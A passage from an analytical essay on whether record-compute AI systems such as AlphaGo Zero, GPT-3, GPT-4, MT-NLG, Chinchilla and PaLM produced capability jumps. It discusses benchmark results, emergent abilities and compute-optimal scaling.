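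Winning the 100–0 match also took only a fraction of the compute that makes AlphaGo Zero an outlier. The version that won had trained for three days on about five million games. The version that beat Master came from a separate run, which started again from random play with a network about twice as deep. That run took 40 days and 30 million games, according to *Self-taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go*, a 2017 news report. With a sixth of the games and about half the compute per game, the three-day run would have used about a twelfth as much compute, or 3e22 FLOP, which is still nearly four times as much as any model before Master.

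Axios reported that AlphaGo Zero used less computing power than earlier versions. That is true of the machines it played on but not of its training, for which DeepMind used far more compute. A database of training compute doesn't show the reduction during play.

Whether AlphaGo Zero counts as a capability jump depends on the capability. It was a moderate improvement in playing strength over a program that was already superhuman, but it was new in reaching that level from the rules alone. Compute was part of the method, because AlphaGo Zero learned from millions of games against itself, using search to choose its moves, instead of from human games.

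### Whether AlphaGo was a discontinuity

Researchers have disagreed about whether AlphaGo broke the trend in computer Go or only appeared to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, argued that it broke the trend in performance while adding very little to the technology already available. If he is right, smooth technical progress gives little assurance that capabilities will advance smoothly too.

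Brundage thought that much of the apparent break came from hardware. Here the relevant hardware is what AlphaGo used while playing, which is separate from its training compute. Crazy Stone ran on 32 CPUs and no GPUs. DeepMind tested AlphaGo on anything from one machine to a large cluster:

| Version of AlphaGo | Hardware during play | Elo rating | Lead over Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster version that played Fan Hui | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 3,140 | 1,211 |
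| Standard single machine | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2,890 | 961 |
| Smallest single machine | 48 CPUs, 1 GPU | about 2,200 | about 270 |

An amateur rank, or dan, on the server where these programs played is worth about 230 points, so the cluster version was about five dan ahead of Crazy Stone and the smallest version only about one. Brundage suspected that the smallest version might not have beaten the newest edition of Zen, another leading program, which had started using neural networks and briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. He also wanted to allow for effort, since some 15 to 20 people worked on AlphaGo, while one or two at Facebook had built a rival program that gained two or three dan in a few months.

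This argument makes AlphaGo's strength much less surprising, but probably not by as much as the table suggests. The ratings aren't strictly comparable, since the hardware tests allowed two seconds a move and the tournament with Crazy Stone allowed five. More importantly, as Brundage acknowledged, nobody had run the older programs on a similar cluster. If they would have gained little from it, then AlphaGo's ability to play better with more hardware was itself an advance in method.

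The networks were also strong with hardly any computation during play. The self-play policy network, choosing moves with no search, won 85% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier network of this kind, trained only on human games, had won 11%. This large gain came from training and did not depend on the cluster. Pachi was about 600 points weaker than Crazy Stone, so the result doesn't show that the network alone was better than every older program.

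How far ahead of schedule AlphaGo was depends on when the trend starts. Zen had reached 5 dan by 2011 and was at 6 dan in DeepMind's comparison, a gain of one dan in about four years. At that rate, a five-dan lead would take about 20 years to gain. But progress before 2011 had been much faster. That year, Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which Brundage counted as one year off. The games researcher Michael Bowling told Brundage in 2015 that it would take five years at most. Rémi Coulom, the author of Crazy Stone, had expected it to take another decade. Brundage himself guessed that AlphaGo might have been a few years early.

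Brundage also extrapolated DeepMind's hardware results to the longer thinking time of the coming match with Lee Sedol. The projected rating was near 3,500, about Lee Sedol's level, without counting any improvements to the program. AlphaGo's victory two weeks later fits the projection but doesn't confirm that hardware was the reason, because DeepMind had also been improving the program.

Over a longer period, progress in Go looks gradual. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, a study for the research group AI Impacts, Grace (2020) found that programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level. Grace dates superhuman play to 2017. The May version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie that year, but one short match didn't prove it was the better player. The October version beat the May version in 89% of games, so it would have been stronger than Ke Jie even if the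 May version could win only slightly more than 11% of games against him.

*Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse*, an essay on the AI Impacts data, concludes that Go programs improved gradually up to AlphaGo and then made a "pretty big leap". That seems the fairest reading. After thirty years of slow progress, AlphaGo delivered several years' worth of improvement in one release, but a substantial part of it came from a company willing to use far more hardware and staff than anyone had before.

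### Go programs after AlphaGo Zero

Later programs reached a very high level with much less compute. Facebook's ELF OpenGo, an open reimplementation of the AlphaZero method, trained on thousands of GPUs for about two weeks. In 2019 David Wu's KataGo became stronger than ELF's final version after training for 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. Wu estimated that KataGo needed about one-fiftieth of the compute. Its improvements included better use of search during self-play and extra training targets, such as which player would own each point of the board at the end of the game.

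If the same saving had been available for AlphaGo Zero, its run would have taken about 7e21 FLOP, slightly less than the largest model before Master. This estimate is rough because Wu compared KataGo with ELF, and DeepMind never released AlphaGo Zero for others to play. Wu also already knew that the method worked. Even so, much of the compute that made AlphaGo Zero such an extreme outlier seems to have been needed only because nobody had yet had time to make its methods efficient.

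DeepMind's large runs did not start a trend in games. Rahman and colleagues found no later game-playing model above 1e23 FLOP, although Epoch AI's later table puts the StarCraft program AlphaStar just over that line. In the 2022 dataset AlphaGo Zero kept the compute record for almost four years, until August 2021, and the models that then passed it were all language models. (Other estimates give the record to GPT-3 in 2020.)

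Sevilla and colleagues suggest that compute for games shows no consistent trend because there are too few systems to reveal one, because each game scales differently, or because researchers never advanced game-playing systems as systematically as language and vision. Their cost estimates are consistent with the last explanation. They roughly estimate that AlphaStar cost $12 million, about a third of their figure for AlphaGo Zero two years earlier, and suggest that publicity may have justified such costs. Language models could also earn money from customers, which gave developers a reason to keep paying for larger ones.

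## GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023

GPT-3 is the closest thing in the record to a test of scale alone. OpenAI kept the design of its 2019 model, GPT-2, mostly unchanged and trained a far larger version on far more text. GPT-4 brought another large increase in compute, but OpenAI kept the model's design secret, so it's harder to say what caused its gains.

### How large GPT-3 was

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, calculate its training compute with the usual rule:

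6 × 174.6e9 × 300e9 = 3.14e23 FLOP

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, while GPT-3 was trained on 570 gigabytes, according to the workshop report *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). The largest dense language model before GPT-3 was Microsoft's Turing-NLG, from February 2020, with 17 billion parameters.

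These parameter counts make GPT-3 look more extreme than it was, because compute also depends on the number of training tokens. The 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 was more than seven times the size of RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 language model, but used almost the same compute (4.8e21 FLOP against 4.3e21) because it trained on far fewer tokens. The full GPT-3 used about ten times the compute of T5-11B, the largest model in Google's T5 series. By Epoch's later figures, it used only 2.8 times the compute of Google's chatbot Meena, which Rahman and colleagues list as the first language model above 1e23 FLOP.

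Lyzhov puts GPT-3 ahead of AlphaGo Zero in training compute, while the 2022 dataset puts it slightly behind. The disagreement is about AlphaGo Zero. Anyone can check GPT-3's total with a one-line calculation, but researchers have to reconstruct the compute AlphaGo Zero used over millions of self-play games. Lyzhov's ratio implies about 2.1e23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, compared with 3.4e23 in the dataset. That difference is within the margin of error that Sevilla and colleagues expect, so the two systems are best treated as tied.

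### Few-shot learning

Before GPT-3, developers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it on thousands of labelled examples, which changes its parameters. In few-shot learning, the user instead writes a prompt with solved examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by an unsolved one. The model then continues the text, and its parameters stay the same. One-shot learning uses a single example, and zero-shot learning uses only a description of the task.

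In one demonstration, Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 some invented words with definitions and sample sentences, then defined a "Gigamuru" as a Japanese musical instrument. GPT-3 wrote, "I have a Gigamuru that my uncle gave me as a gift." The researchers were unsure how much such results reflect learning a new task rather than recognising one from training.

To measure the effect of scale, OpenAI trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. Compute therefore rose about 1,400-fold across the series while the method stayed nearly constant. The table shows few-shot scores, in percent, for four of the models.

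| Task | 1.3B (2.4e21 FLOP) | 6.7B (1.2e22) | 13B (2.3e22) | 175B (3.1e23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, general-knowledge questions | 32.1 | 51.6 | 57.5 | 71.2 |
| HellaSwag, choosing the right ending | 54.9 | 67.3 | 71.3 | 79.3 |
| Two-digit addition | 4.5 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 100 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 2.9 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 29.2 |
| Removing symbols inserted into a word | 4.2 | 11.0 | 27.3 | 67.2 |
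| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Scores on knowledge and common sense rose smoothly. On TriviaQA, the smaller models gained about 25 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and the step from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters added about 12. Some slowing is natural as scores get higher, but there is no sign of a sudden improvement at GPT-3's scale. People also got gradually worse at spotting machine-written news as the models grew. They identified short articles correctly 76% of the time for the smallest model, 55% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 52% for GPT-3, where guessing would give 50%. The last two results are within each other's margin of error, so most of GPT-3's ability to write convincing short news was available at a fourteenth of the compute.

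In arithmetic, by contrast, Brown and colleagues describe a significant jump between the 13-billion-parameter model and GPT-3. The smaller model got fewer than one in ten three-digit additions and subtractions right, while GPT-3 got 80% of the additions and 94% of the subtractions. Part of the jump comes from the spacing of the series. Each earlier step multiplied compute by between 1.7 and 2.8, and the last multiplied it by 14, so even a steady improvement would look steep there. But the spacing can't explain two-digit addition, which went from 12% to 55% between the 6.7-billion and 13-billion models with about twice the compute.

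Memorisation isn't a likely explanation either. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 three-digit additions from their test and found only 17 of them. They also found that a bug had left parts of several other benchmarks in the training data, which they didn't fix because retraining would have cost too much. For most of the benchmarks, removing the suspect questions barely changed the score.

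GPT-3 still did poorly on some tasks. On Word in Context (WiC), which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49%, where guessing gives 50%. On ANLI, a deliberately difficult test of whether one statement follows from another, the smaller models were at chance and GPT-3 was a few points above it on the hardest round. Even where GPT-3 did well, specialised models were often better. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks, GPT-3 averaged 71.8. BERT-Large, a much smaller Google model fine-tuned for those tasks, averaged 69.0, and the best fine-tuned result was 89.0.

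GPT-3 was a much bigger jump in versatility than in the best score on any given test. A single model could do passable work on dozens of tasks without being fine-tuned for any of them.

### How specialists received GPT-3

Specialists noticed this at the time. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey of the field, described few-shot and zero-shot learning as "surprising behavior" that came from the increase in scale and was mostly absent in GPT-2. Participants at the workshop found it remarkable that these capabilities came merely from a larger model and more data. Several expected even larger models to be better at learning new skills from a few examples. This is good evidence because both documents appeared within a year of GPT-3 and attribute the new capabilities specifically to scale.

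Shortly before GPT-3 came out, Yonatan Bisk and colleagues argued that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". Part of their evidence, according to Brown and colleagues, was that doubling the size of the largest language model, from 8 to 17 billion parameters, had added only 1.5 points to the score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

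GPT-3 raised the zero-shot record on LAMBADA from 68% to 76%, which Brown and colleagues took as a sign that scaling was still promising. But GPT-3 has ten times as many parameters as the previous record holder, Turing-NLG. That is 3.4 doublings, so the gain was about 2.4 points per doubling, not much better than the rate the sceptics had complained about. The sceptics were roughly right about the gains from scaling but underestimated how far OpenAI would scale, and perhaps how useful the resulting model would be.

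GPT-3's few-shot score on LAMBADA, 86%, is weaker evidence about the effect of scale, although it looks more impressive. The solved examples in the prompt showed the model that the answer should be exactly one word. With these examples, the 2.7-billion-parameter version scored 78% and beat Turing-NLG, which was six times larger. The same format roughly halved the smallest model's score, so few-shot prompting only raised scores above a certain model size.

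Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 repeated and contradicted itself in long passages and had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in the fridge. They warned that scaling up pure next-token prediction might eventually reach its limits, or already be reaching them. They also suggested that WiC might need a model that reads text in both directions, whereas GPT-3 reads only from left to right.

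The suggested change turned out to be unnecessary. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and the same one-directional design as GPT-3, scored above chance on WiC after training with 2.5e24 FLOP, eight times GPT-3's compute.

### Emergent abilities and scoring rules

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects the WiC result and many others like it. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it. Scores stay near chance until training compute reaches some threshold, then rise well above chance. For models in the GPT-3 series, the paper puts the threshold at about 2.3e22 FLOP for three-digit addition and subtraction, and at 3.1e23 FLOP for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

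If such thresholds are real, a compute outlier might cross several in one release. But the thresholds vary between models. LaMDA, another Google model, needed about 1e23 FLOP for arithmetic that a GPT-3 model could do with about a quarter of that, and Wei and colleagues note that better data can lower the requirement.

They also point out that the scoring rule can create an apparent threshold. Suppose an answer has five digits and the model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then correct with probability p^5. As p rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the score under exact matching rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. The score is close to zero at first and then climbs steeply, even though the model improves gradually.

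Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo generalized this objection in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They argued that most sharp transitions come from scoring rules that give no partial credit, and that the same models improve smoothly under finer measures, such as the number of digits that must change to correct the answer.

GPT-3's arithmetic scores allow a rough test of the objection. If every answer in two-digit addition had two digits, scores of 12%, 55% and 100% would imply accuracies of about 34%, 74% and 100% per digit. This curve is less steep, but a rise from 34% to 74% with twice the compute is still abrupt. The test is rough because errors in different digits can be related, as when a model fails to carry a one, and because there was only one training run at each size. Still, the scoring rule seems to explain only part of the jump.

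Wei and colleagues replied that emergence also occurs on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to be exactly right. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because a model also gets no credit on a multiple-choice question until the right option becomes its top choice, however much closer it has come. They found that loss on six emergent tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, was improving even in small models whose scores were still near chance.

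Specifying what jumped resolves much of the dispute. The probability that a model assigns to the right answer may rise smoothly, but people need the whole answer to be correct. A bookkeeper has no use for a program that gets four out of five digits right, so going from that to correct sums is a real capability jump even if nothing abrupt happened during training. The scoring-rule argument is a stronger objection to the claim that nobody could have predicted the jump than to the claim that the jump was real.

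### GPT-4's training compute

OpenAI tested that claim with GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withholds the training details, citing competition and safety. Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1e25 FLOP, which is 67 times GPT-3's compute and about 8 times that of PaLM, the largest earlier language model excluding versions of PaLM with extra training.

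Whether this makes GPT-4 an outlier depends on when one draws the trend. Extending Sevilla and colleagues' large-scale trend from early 2022 to GPT-4's release gives

8e23 × 10^(0.36 × 1.1) ≈ 2.0e24 FLOP

so GPT-4 was about ten times above the trend for flagship models as an observer would have known it beforehand. But a line that passes through GPT-3 and grows fivefold a year, Epoch's current estimate for frontier language models, reaches 2.8e25 by March 2023, slightly more than GPT-4 used. Like GPT-3 before it, GPT-4 helps to define the trend it lies on.

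The estimate of GPT-4's training compute is also uncertain. If it were three times too high, GPT-4 would still have used over 20 times as much compute as GPT-3, but it would be only 3.5 times above the earlier flagship trend. GPT-4 almost certainly set a record for training compute, and was probably an outlier for its time.

### Gains over GPT-3.5

OpenAI compared GPT-4 mainly with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. The last column below lists the best earlier result from any system, including systems built or tuned for that test.

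| Benchmark | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 57 academic and professional subjects | 70.0 | 86.4 | 75.2 |
| HellaSwag, choosing the right ending | 85.5 | 95.3 | 85.6 |
| GSM-8K, school mathematics problems | 57.1 | 92.0 | 87.3 |
| HumanEval, short programming tasks | 48.1 | 67.0 | 65.8 |
| DROP, reading and arithmetic | 64.1 | 80.9 | 88.4 |

GPT-4 gained between 10 and 35 points over GPT-3.5. Against the best earlier systems, it gained between 1 and 11 points on four tests and fell short on DROP. The coding result is the most telling, because the earlier system that scored 65.8 was GPT-3.5 itself with an added method for choosing among its answers. For a single general model, GPT-4 was a large step forward, but a user willing to build a special system for each task would have noticed much less of one. (The GSM-8K score also needs some caution, since OpenAI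 had included part of that benchmark's training set in GPT-4's pretraining data.)

GPT-4's best-known results came from exams written for people. It scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, the test that qualifies American lawyers, while GPT-3.5 scored 213. OpenAI put these scores at about the 90th and 10th percentiles. On the quantitative part of the Graduate Record Examination, used for admission to graduate schools, GPT-3.5 scored at about the 25th percentile and GPT-4 at about the 80th.

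GPT-4's bar exam percentile depends on the comparison group, as does whether a model counts as a compute outlier. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, a 2025 paper on legal reasoning, summarises Martinez's critique that the 90th percentile came from comparing GPT-4 with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had already failed it in July and score well below the usual level. A more representative group would place GPT-4 lower. The paper also criticises the bar exam study for reporting only GPT-4's best performances and not using the standard grading rubrics. None of this obviously removes the 85-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which doesn't depend on who else sat the exam.

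The gains were also uneven. GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on two advanced high-school English exams or on the GRE's writing section. It solved 3 of 45 hard programming problems on LeetCode, a practice site, where GPT-3.5 had solved none. On AMC 10, a school mathematics competition, GPT-4 scored 30, lower than GPT-3.5's 36.

OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training, so its gains on those questions came mostly from pretraining, the stage that used most of the compute. This is consistent with scale being the main cause of the improvement. But OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's data or training method, and its report didn't give GPT-3.5's compute, so nobody outside the company can separate the effect of scale from that of better training.

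### Predicting GPT-4 in advance

Very large training runs leave little room for trial and error, so OpenAI wanted to predict how GPT-4 would turn out before paying for the full run. Shortly after training began, it fitted a scaling law to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. If Epoch's estimate of GPT-4's compute is right, that is at most 2.1e21 FLOP, slightly less than the 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 used. The scaling law included a floor below which loss could not fall, however much compute was used. Extrapolating it gave a highly accurate prediction of GPT-4's final loss on a body of code excluded from its training data.

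OpenAI also predicted part of GPT-4's coding ability, from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. It used HumanEval, but didn't extrapolate the ordinary score. For each problem, it estimated the pass rate, the fraction of a model's attempts that succeed, and took the logarithm. The average then followed an approximate power law:

−average log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Critics of emergence recommend this kind of finer measure. A model that goes from solving a problem once in a thousand attempts to once in a hundred has improved a great deal, although a single attempt would still almost always fail. The logarithm shows this improvement long before the ordinary score does.

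OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, divided the rest into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before training finished. The published curve, for the third-easiest group, fits very well. The predictions for most of the other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The method only works on problems that every smaller model solves at least occasionally, so it can't forecast an ability that those models don't show at all.

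This is fairly strong evidence that a capability jump need not surprise the developer. GPT-4's coding gains looked large to everyone who had only seen GPT-3.5, but OpenAI could predict many of them from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. The evidence covers only loss and one coding benchmark, though, and OpenAI published no comparable forecast for the exams.

OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 reversed a downward trend on Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a past decision by the odds at the time instead of by its outcome. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on the test, so extrapolating from them would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

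Later research hasn't produced a general method from OpenAI's forecasting success. Most of the tasks that Lourie and colleagues re-examined did not improve predictably, and *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, still treats whether emergent abilities exist as an open question. Loss has proved much easier to forecast than which tasks will show a noticeable difference.

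## Megatron-Turing NLG and Chinchilla, 2021 to 2022

In October 2021, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Megatron-Turing NLG (MT-NLG), a language model with 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3. According to the 2022 dataset, it used about four times the training compute of AlphaGo Zero, more than any earlier run. Few people remember it as a capability jump. Five months later, DeepMind's Chinchilla scored higher on most of the tests given to both models, with about an eighth of the parameters and two-thirds of the compute.

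### The Megatron-Turing run

MT-NLG had a standard GPT-style design, and much of the work went into getting it to run. According to Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022), in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, the parameters and the values needed to update them took more than 10 terabytes of memory, while each GPU had 80 gigabytes. The engineers therefore split each copy of the model across 280 GPUs, and they trained several copies in parallel.

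The model trained on 270 billion tokens, slightly fewer than GPT-3. The usual rule gives

6 × 530e9 × 270e9 = 8.6e23 FLOP

or 2.7 times GPT-3's compute. Smith and colleagues also report how fast the hardware ran. With 2,240 GPUs, each performing 126 trillion operations per second, a batch of 3.9 million tokens took 60.1 seconds. The full run needed about 68,700 batches, so the total is

2,240 × 126e12 × 60.1 × 68,700 ≈ 1.2e24 FLOP

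The hardware count is about a third higher than the estimate from the rule of 6 operations per parameter per token, probably because the GPUs calculated some intermediate results twice to save memory. This common technique raises the number of operations to about 8. MT-NLG used 2.5 times AlphaGo Zero's compute by the rule and 3.4 times by the hardware count, so the factor of four in the 2022 dataset is somewhat high.

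Whether MT-NLG set a compute record also depends on the source. Epoch AI's later table lists Google's FLAN 137B, dated a month before MT-NLG, at 2.0e24 FLOP. That entry is doubtful, because FLAN is a fine-tuned version of LaMDA, which the same table lists at 3.6e23 FLOP, and fine-tuning should have added little compute. Without FLAN, MT-NLG held the record for ten weeks, until Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan passed it.

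### Modest gains over GPT-3

Smith and colleagues compared MT-NLG with GPT-3 on eight tasks. These are the few-shot scores, in percent, with the best fine-tuned system where they list one:

| Task | GPT-3 | MT-NLG | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, predicting the last word | 86.4 | 87.2 | not listed |
| BoolQ, yes/no questions about a text | 77.5 | 84.8 | 91.4 |
| RACE-h, school reading comprehension | 46.8 | 47.9 | 91.4 |
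| Winogrande, working out what a pronoun refers to | 77.7 | 78.9 | 91.3 |
| HellaSwag, choosing the right ending | 79.3 | 82.4 | 93.9 |
| PiQA, everyday physical tasks | 82.3 | 83.2 | 90.1 |
| ANLI round 2, whether one statement follows from another | 34.0 | 39.6 | 51.4 |
| WiC, whether a word keeps its meaning | 55.3 | 58.5 | 77.9 |

(The WiC scores come from the benchmark's development set, which is probably why GPT-3 does better here than the 49% in its own paper.)

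The median gain is about two points. MT-NLG set records for models used without fine-tuning, but it let users do little that GPT-3 couldn't already do.

One reason is that the increase in compute was small. On HellaSwag, the full GPT-3 scored 8 points higher than its 13-billion-parameter version with 14 times the compute, a gain of about 7 points per tenfold increase. MT-NLG added 3.1 points with 2.7 times the compute, which is also about 7 points per tenfold increase. On this test, at least, MT-NLG's gain matched the trend in the GPT-3 series. GPT-3 had used about 160 times as much compute as GPT-2, so its gains could be far more surprising.

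There is little evidence of how specialists received the model, and a lack of excitement is hard to document. Windows Central's *Megatron gets a tune-up courtesy of Microsoft and NVIDIA* repeated the companies' description of it as the "world's largest and most powerful generative language model", along with their admission that it was biased. In *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, Narang and Chowdhery (2022) list it among recent models that had achieved state-of-the-art few-shot results through scale. Neither article describes it as a break from earlier models. Smith and colleagues advised against deploying the model without countermeasures against bias.

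Microsoft's announcement, *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, presented the model's low token count as a strength because it showed that larger models learn faster. DeepMind soon found that training on so few tokens was a serious weakness.

### How to split a compute budget

Since training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, a developer with a fixed compute budget can make a model larger only by training it on less text. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded in 2020 that developers should use most of any extra compute to make models larger. For a tenfold increase in compute, they advised making the model 5.5 times larger and using 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and DeepMind's Gopher (December 2021) range from 175 to 280 billion parameters, and all three trained on about 300 billion tokens.

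Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reopened the question at DeepMind. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split in three ways:

- **Training curves.** They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time. For every amount of compute, they noted which run had the lowest loss, and then fitted a power law to the sizes of the winners.
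- **Fixed budgets.** They chose nine budgets between 6e18 and 3e21 FLOP and trained models of many sizes on each. Very small and very large models both did badly, so loss plotted against size formed a valley. The bottom of the valley gave the best size for that budget.
- **A formula for loss.** They fitted all the results to L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect model. The other two terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and too little data. With compute fixed, a larger N shrinks one penalty and increases the other, and the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)).

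Under the three methods, the best number of parameters grew as compute to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 respectively, compared with 0.73 in the earlier work. Parameters and tokens should therefore grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, the best model is roughly three times larger and trained on roughly three times as much text.

Hoffmann and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, and a model does best when the decline ends with the training. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models and measured losses partway through training, which made short runs look worse than they would have with their own schedules. Small compute budgets therefore seemed to need more data than they did, and the need for data seemed to grow more slowly with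 compute than it does. Many of the earlier models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, which made it riskier to extrapolate to the largest models.

The new estimates have problems too. For the formula method, Hoffmann and colleagues report an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent, which is implausibly narrow for a few hundred training runs. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that partly reconstructed their data, disputes the confidence intervals. The methods also give different optimal sizes for Gopher's compute budget. The optimum is 40 billion parameters with the formula and 67 billion with the training curves, though both are far below Gopher's 280 billion.

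The Chinchilla result is usually summarised as a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio only minimises loss for a fixed training budget. A developer who expects many users may train a smaller model on much more text because it will be cheaper to run.

### Gopher and Chinchilla

The largest of the fixed compute budgets was about 1/190 of Gopher's, so Hoffmann and colleagues tested their extrapolation by training a new model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as many tokens.

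| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute by the usual rule (FLOP) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.1e23 | 43.9 |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6e23 | not reported |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0e23 | 60.0 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9e23 | 67.6 |

Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU and did worse on four. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, it averaged 65.1%, compared with 54.4% for Gopher. Models trained with the same amount of compute can therefore differ in capability, and in this case a developer could have worked out the better way to use that compute from much smaller experiments.

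The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Chinchilla was also trained with a better optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters), a slightly different mix of text and a modified tokenizer. Its training text was more than four times larger and so more likely to include some test material, which is why Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on its language-modelling results than on tests such as MMLU. There were also only two runs at this scale. But Chinchilla's advantage is broad, and Hoffmann and colleagues had predicted it from the smaller experiments, so the different split of compute between model size and training text is probably the main cause.

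Judged by its scores, Chinchilla was arguably a capability jump. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Chinchilla passed the second figure more than a year early. Gopher had already passed the first, scoring 16 points above GPT-3 with the same number of training tokens and only 1.6 times the compute. The split of compute between parameters and tokens can't explain that gain, since Gopher had even fewer tokens per parameter than GPT-3. Better training data is a more likely explanation.

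### How far MT-NLG was from the recommended ratio

MT-NLG had 270 / 530 = 0.51 tokens per parameter, about a fortieth of the recommended 20. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters should train on 11.0 trillion tokens, using 3.4e25 FLOP. Microsoft and NVIDIA had a fortieth of that compute, so they could not have trained a model of this size properly. They could have trained a smaller one. Putting tokens = 20 × parameters into the usual rule gives compute = 120 × parameters², so the best size for their budget was

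√(8.6e23 / 120) ≈ 85 billion parameters

trained on about 1.7 trillion tokens. MT-NLG was more than six times too large and had less than a sixth of the data it needed. Its whole dataset contained only 339 billion tokens, so a better split would also have required much more text.

It is less certain how much capability MT-NLG lost to this bad split. In zero-shot tests, Chinchilla scored 83.7% on BoolQ against 78.2% for MT-NLG, and 74.9% against 73.0% on Winogrande. It led by less than a point on HellaSwag and LAMBADA, and was slightly behind on PiQA. These margins are small, though Chinchilla used a third less compute. Chinchilla's lead over Gopher was also under 5 points on each of these tests, but it was about 8 points on MMLU and 11 on both BIG-bench and RACE-h. MT-NLG has no published MMLU score, and its RACE-h score comes from a different prompt format than Chinchilla's. Most of the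 tests that MT-NLG and Chinchilla share may be poor at separating models of this generation, in which case they understate the capability lost.

### PaLM

Google announced PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, in April 2022. It was almost the same size as MT-NLG but used nearly three times the compute, 2.5e24 FLOP in Epoch AI's table. By the usual rule, that implies about 770 billion training tokens, so nearly all of the extra compute went into training on more data. Even so, PaLM was trained on only 1.4 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla's results came out six days before the announcement, too late to change the run.

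Narang and Chowdhery reported state-of-the-art few-shot results on most of the hundreds of tasks they tried, often by significant margins, and described scale as "unlocking new capabilities" in their summary. Google also reported abrupt gains on some BIG-bench tasks, where the full model scored far above the trend from its smaller versions. The doubts about scoring rules and emergent abilities apply here too.

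The judgment that PaLM was a jump came mainly from Google. Its announcement had "breakthrough performance" in the title, and Wei and Tay, who used PaLM as evidence in their paper on emergence, also worked there. Somewhat more independent support came a year later, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and listed a fine-tuned version of PaLM as having the best earlier MMLU result, 75.2%. PaLM is best treated as a borderline case. The case for calling it a capability jump is much stronger than for MT-NLG, but the evidence that it surprised people outside Google is weaker than the evidence of surprise at GPT-3.

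### A record that was not an outlier

How large these runs look depends heavily on the trend they are compared with. The table below gives each model's compute, as listed by Epoch AI, as a multiple of three trends at the model's release. Two are the trends that Sevilla and colleagues fitted, and the third is the line through GPT-3 that grows fivefold a year.

| Model | Regular-scale trend | Large-scale trend | Line through GPT-3 |
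|---|---|---|---|
| MT-NLG | 65 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Gopher | 38 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Chinchilla | 23 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| PaLM | 95 | 2.8 | 0.4 |

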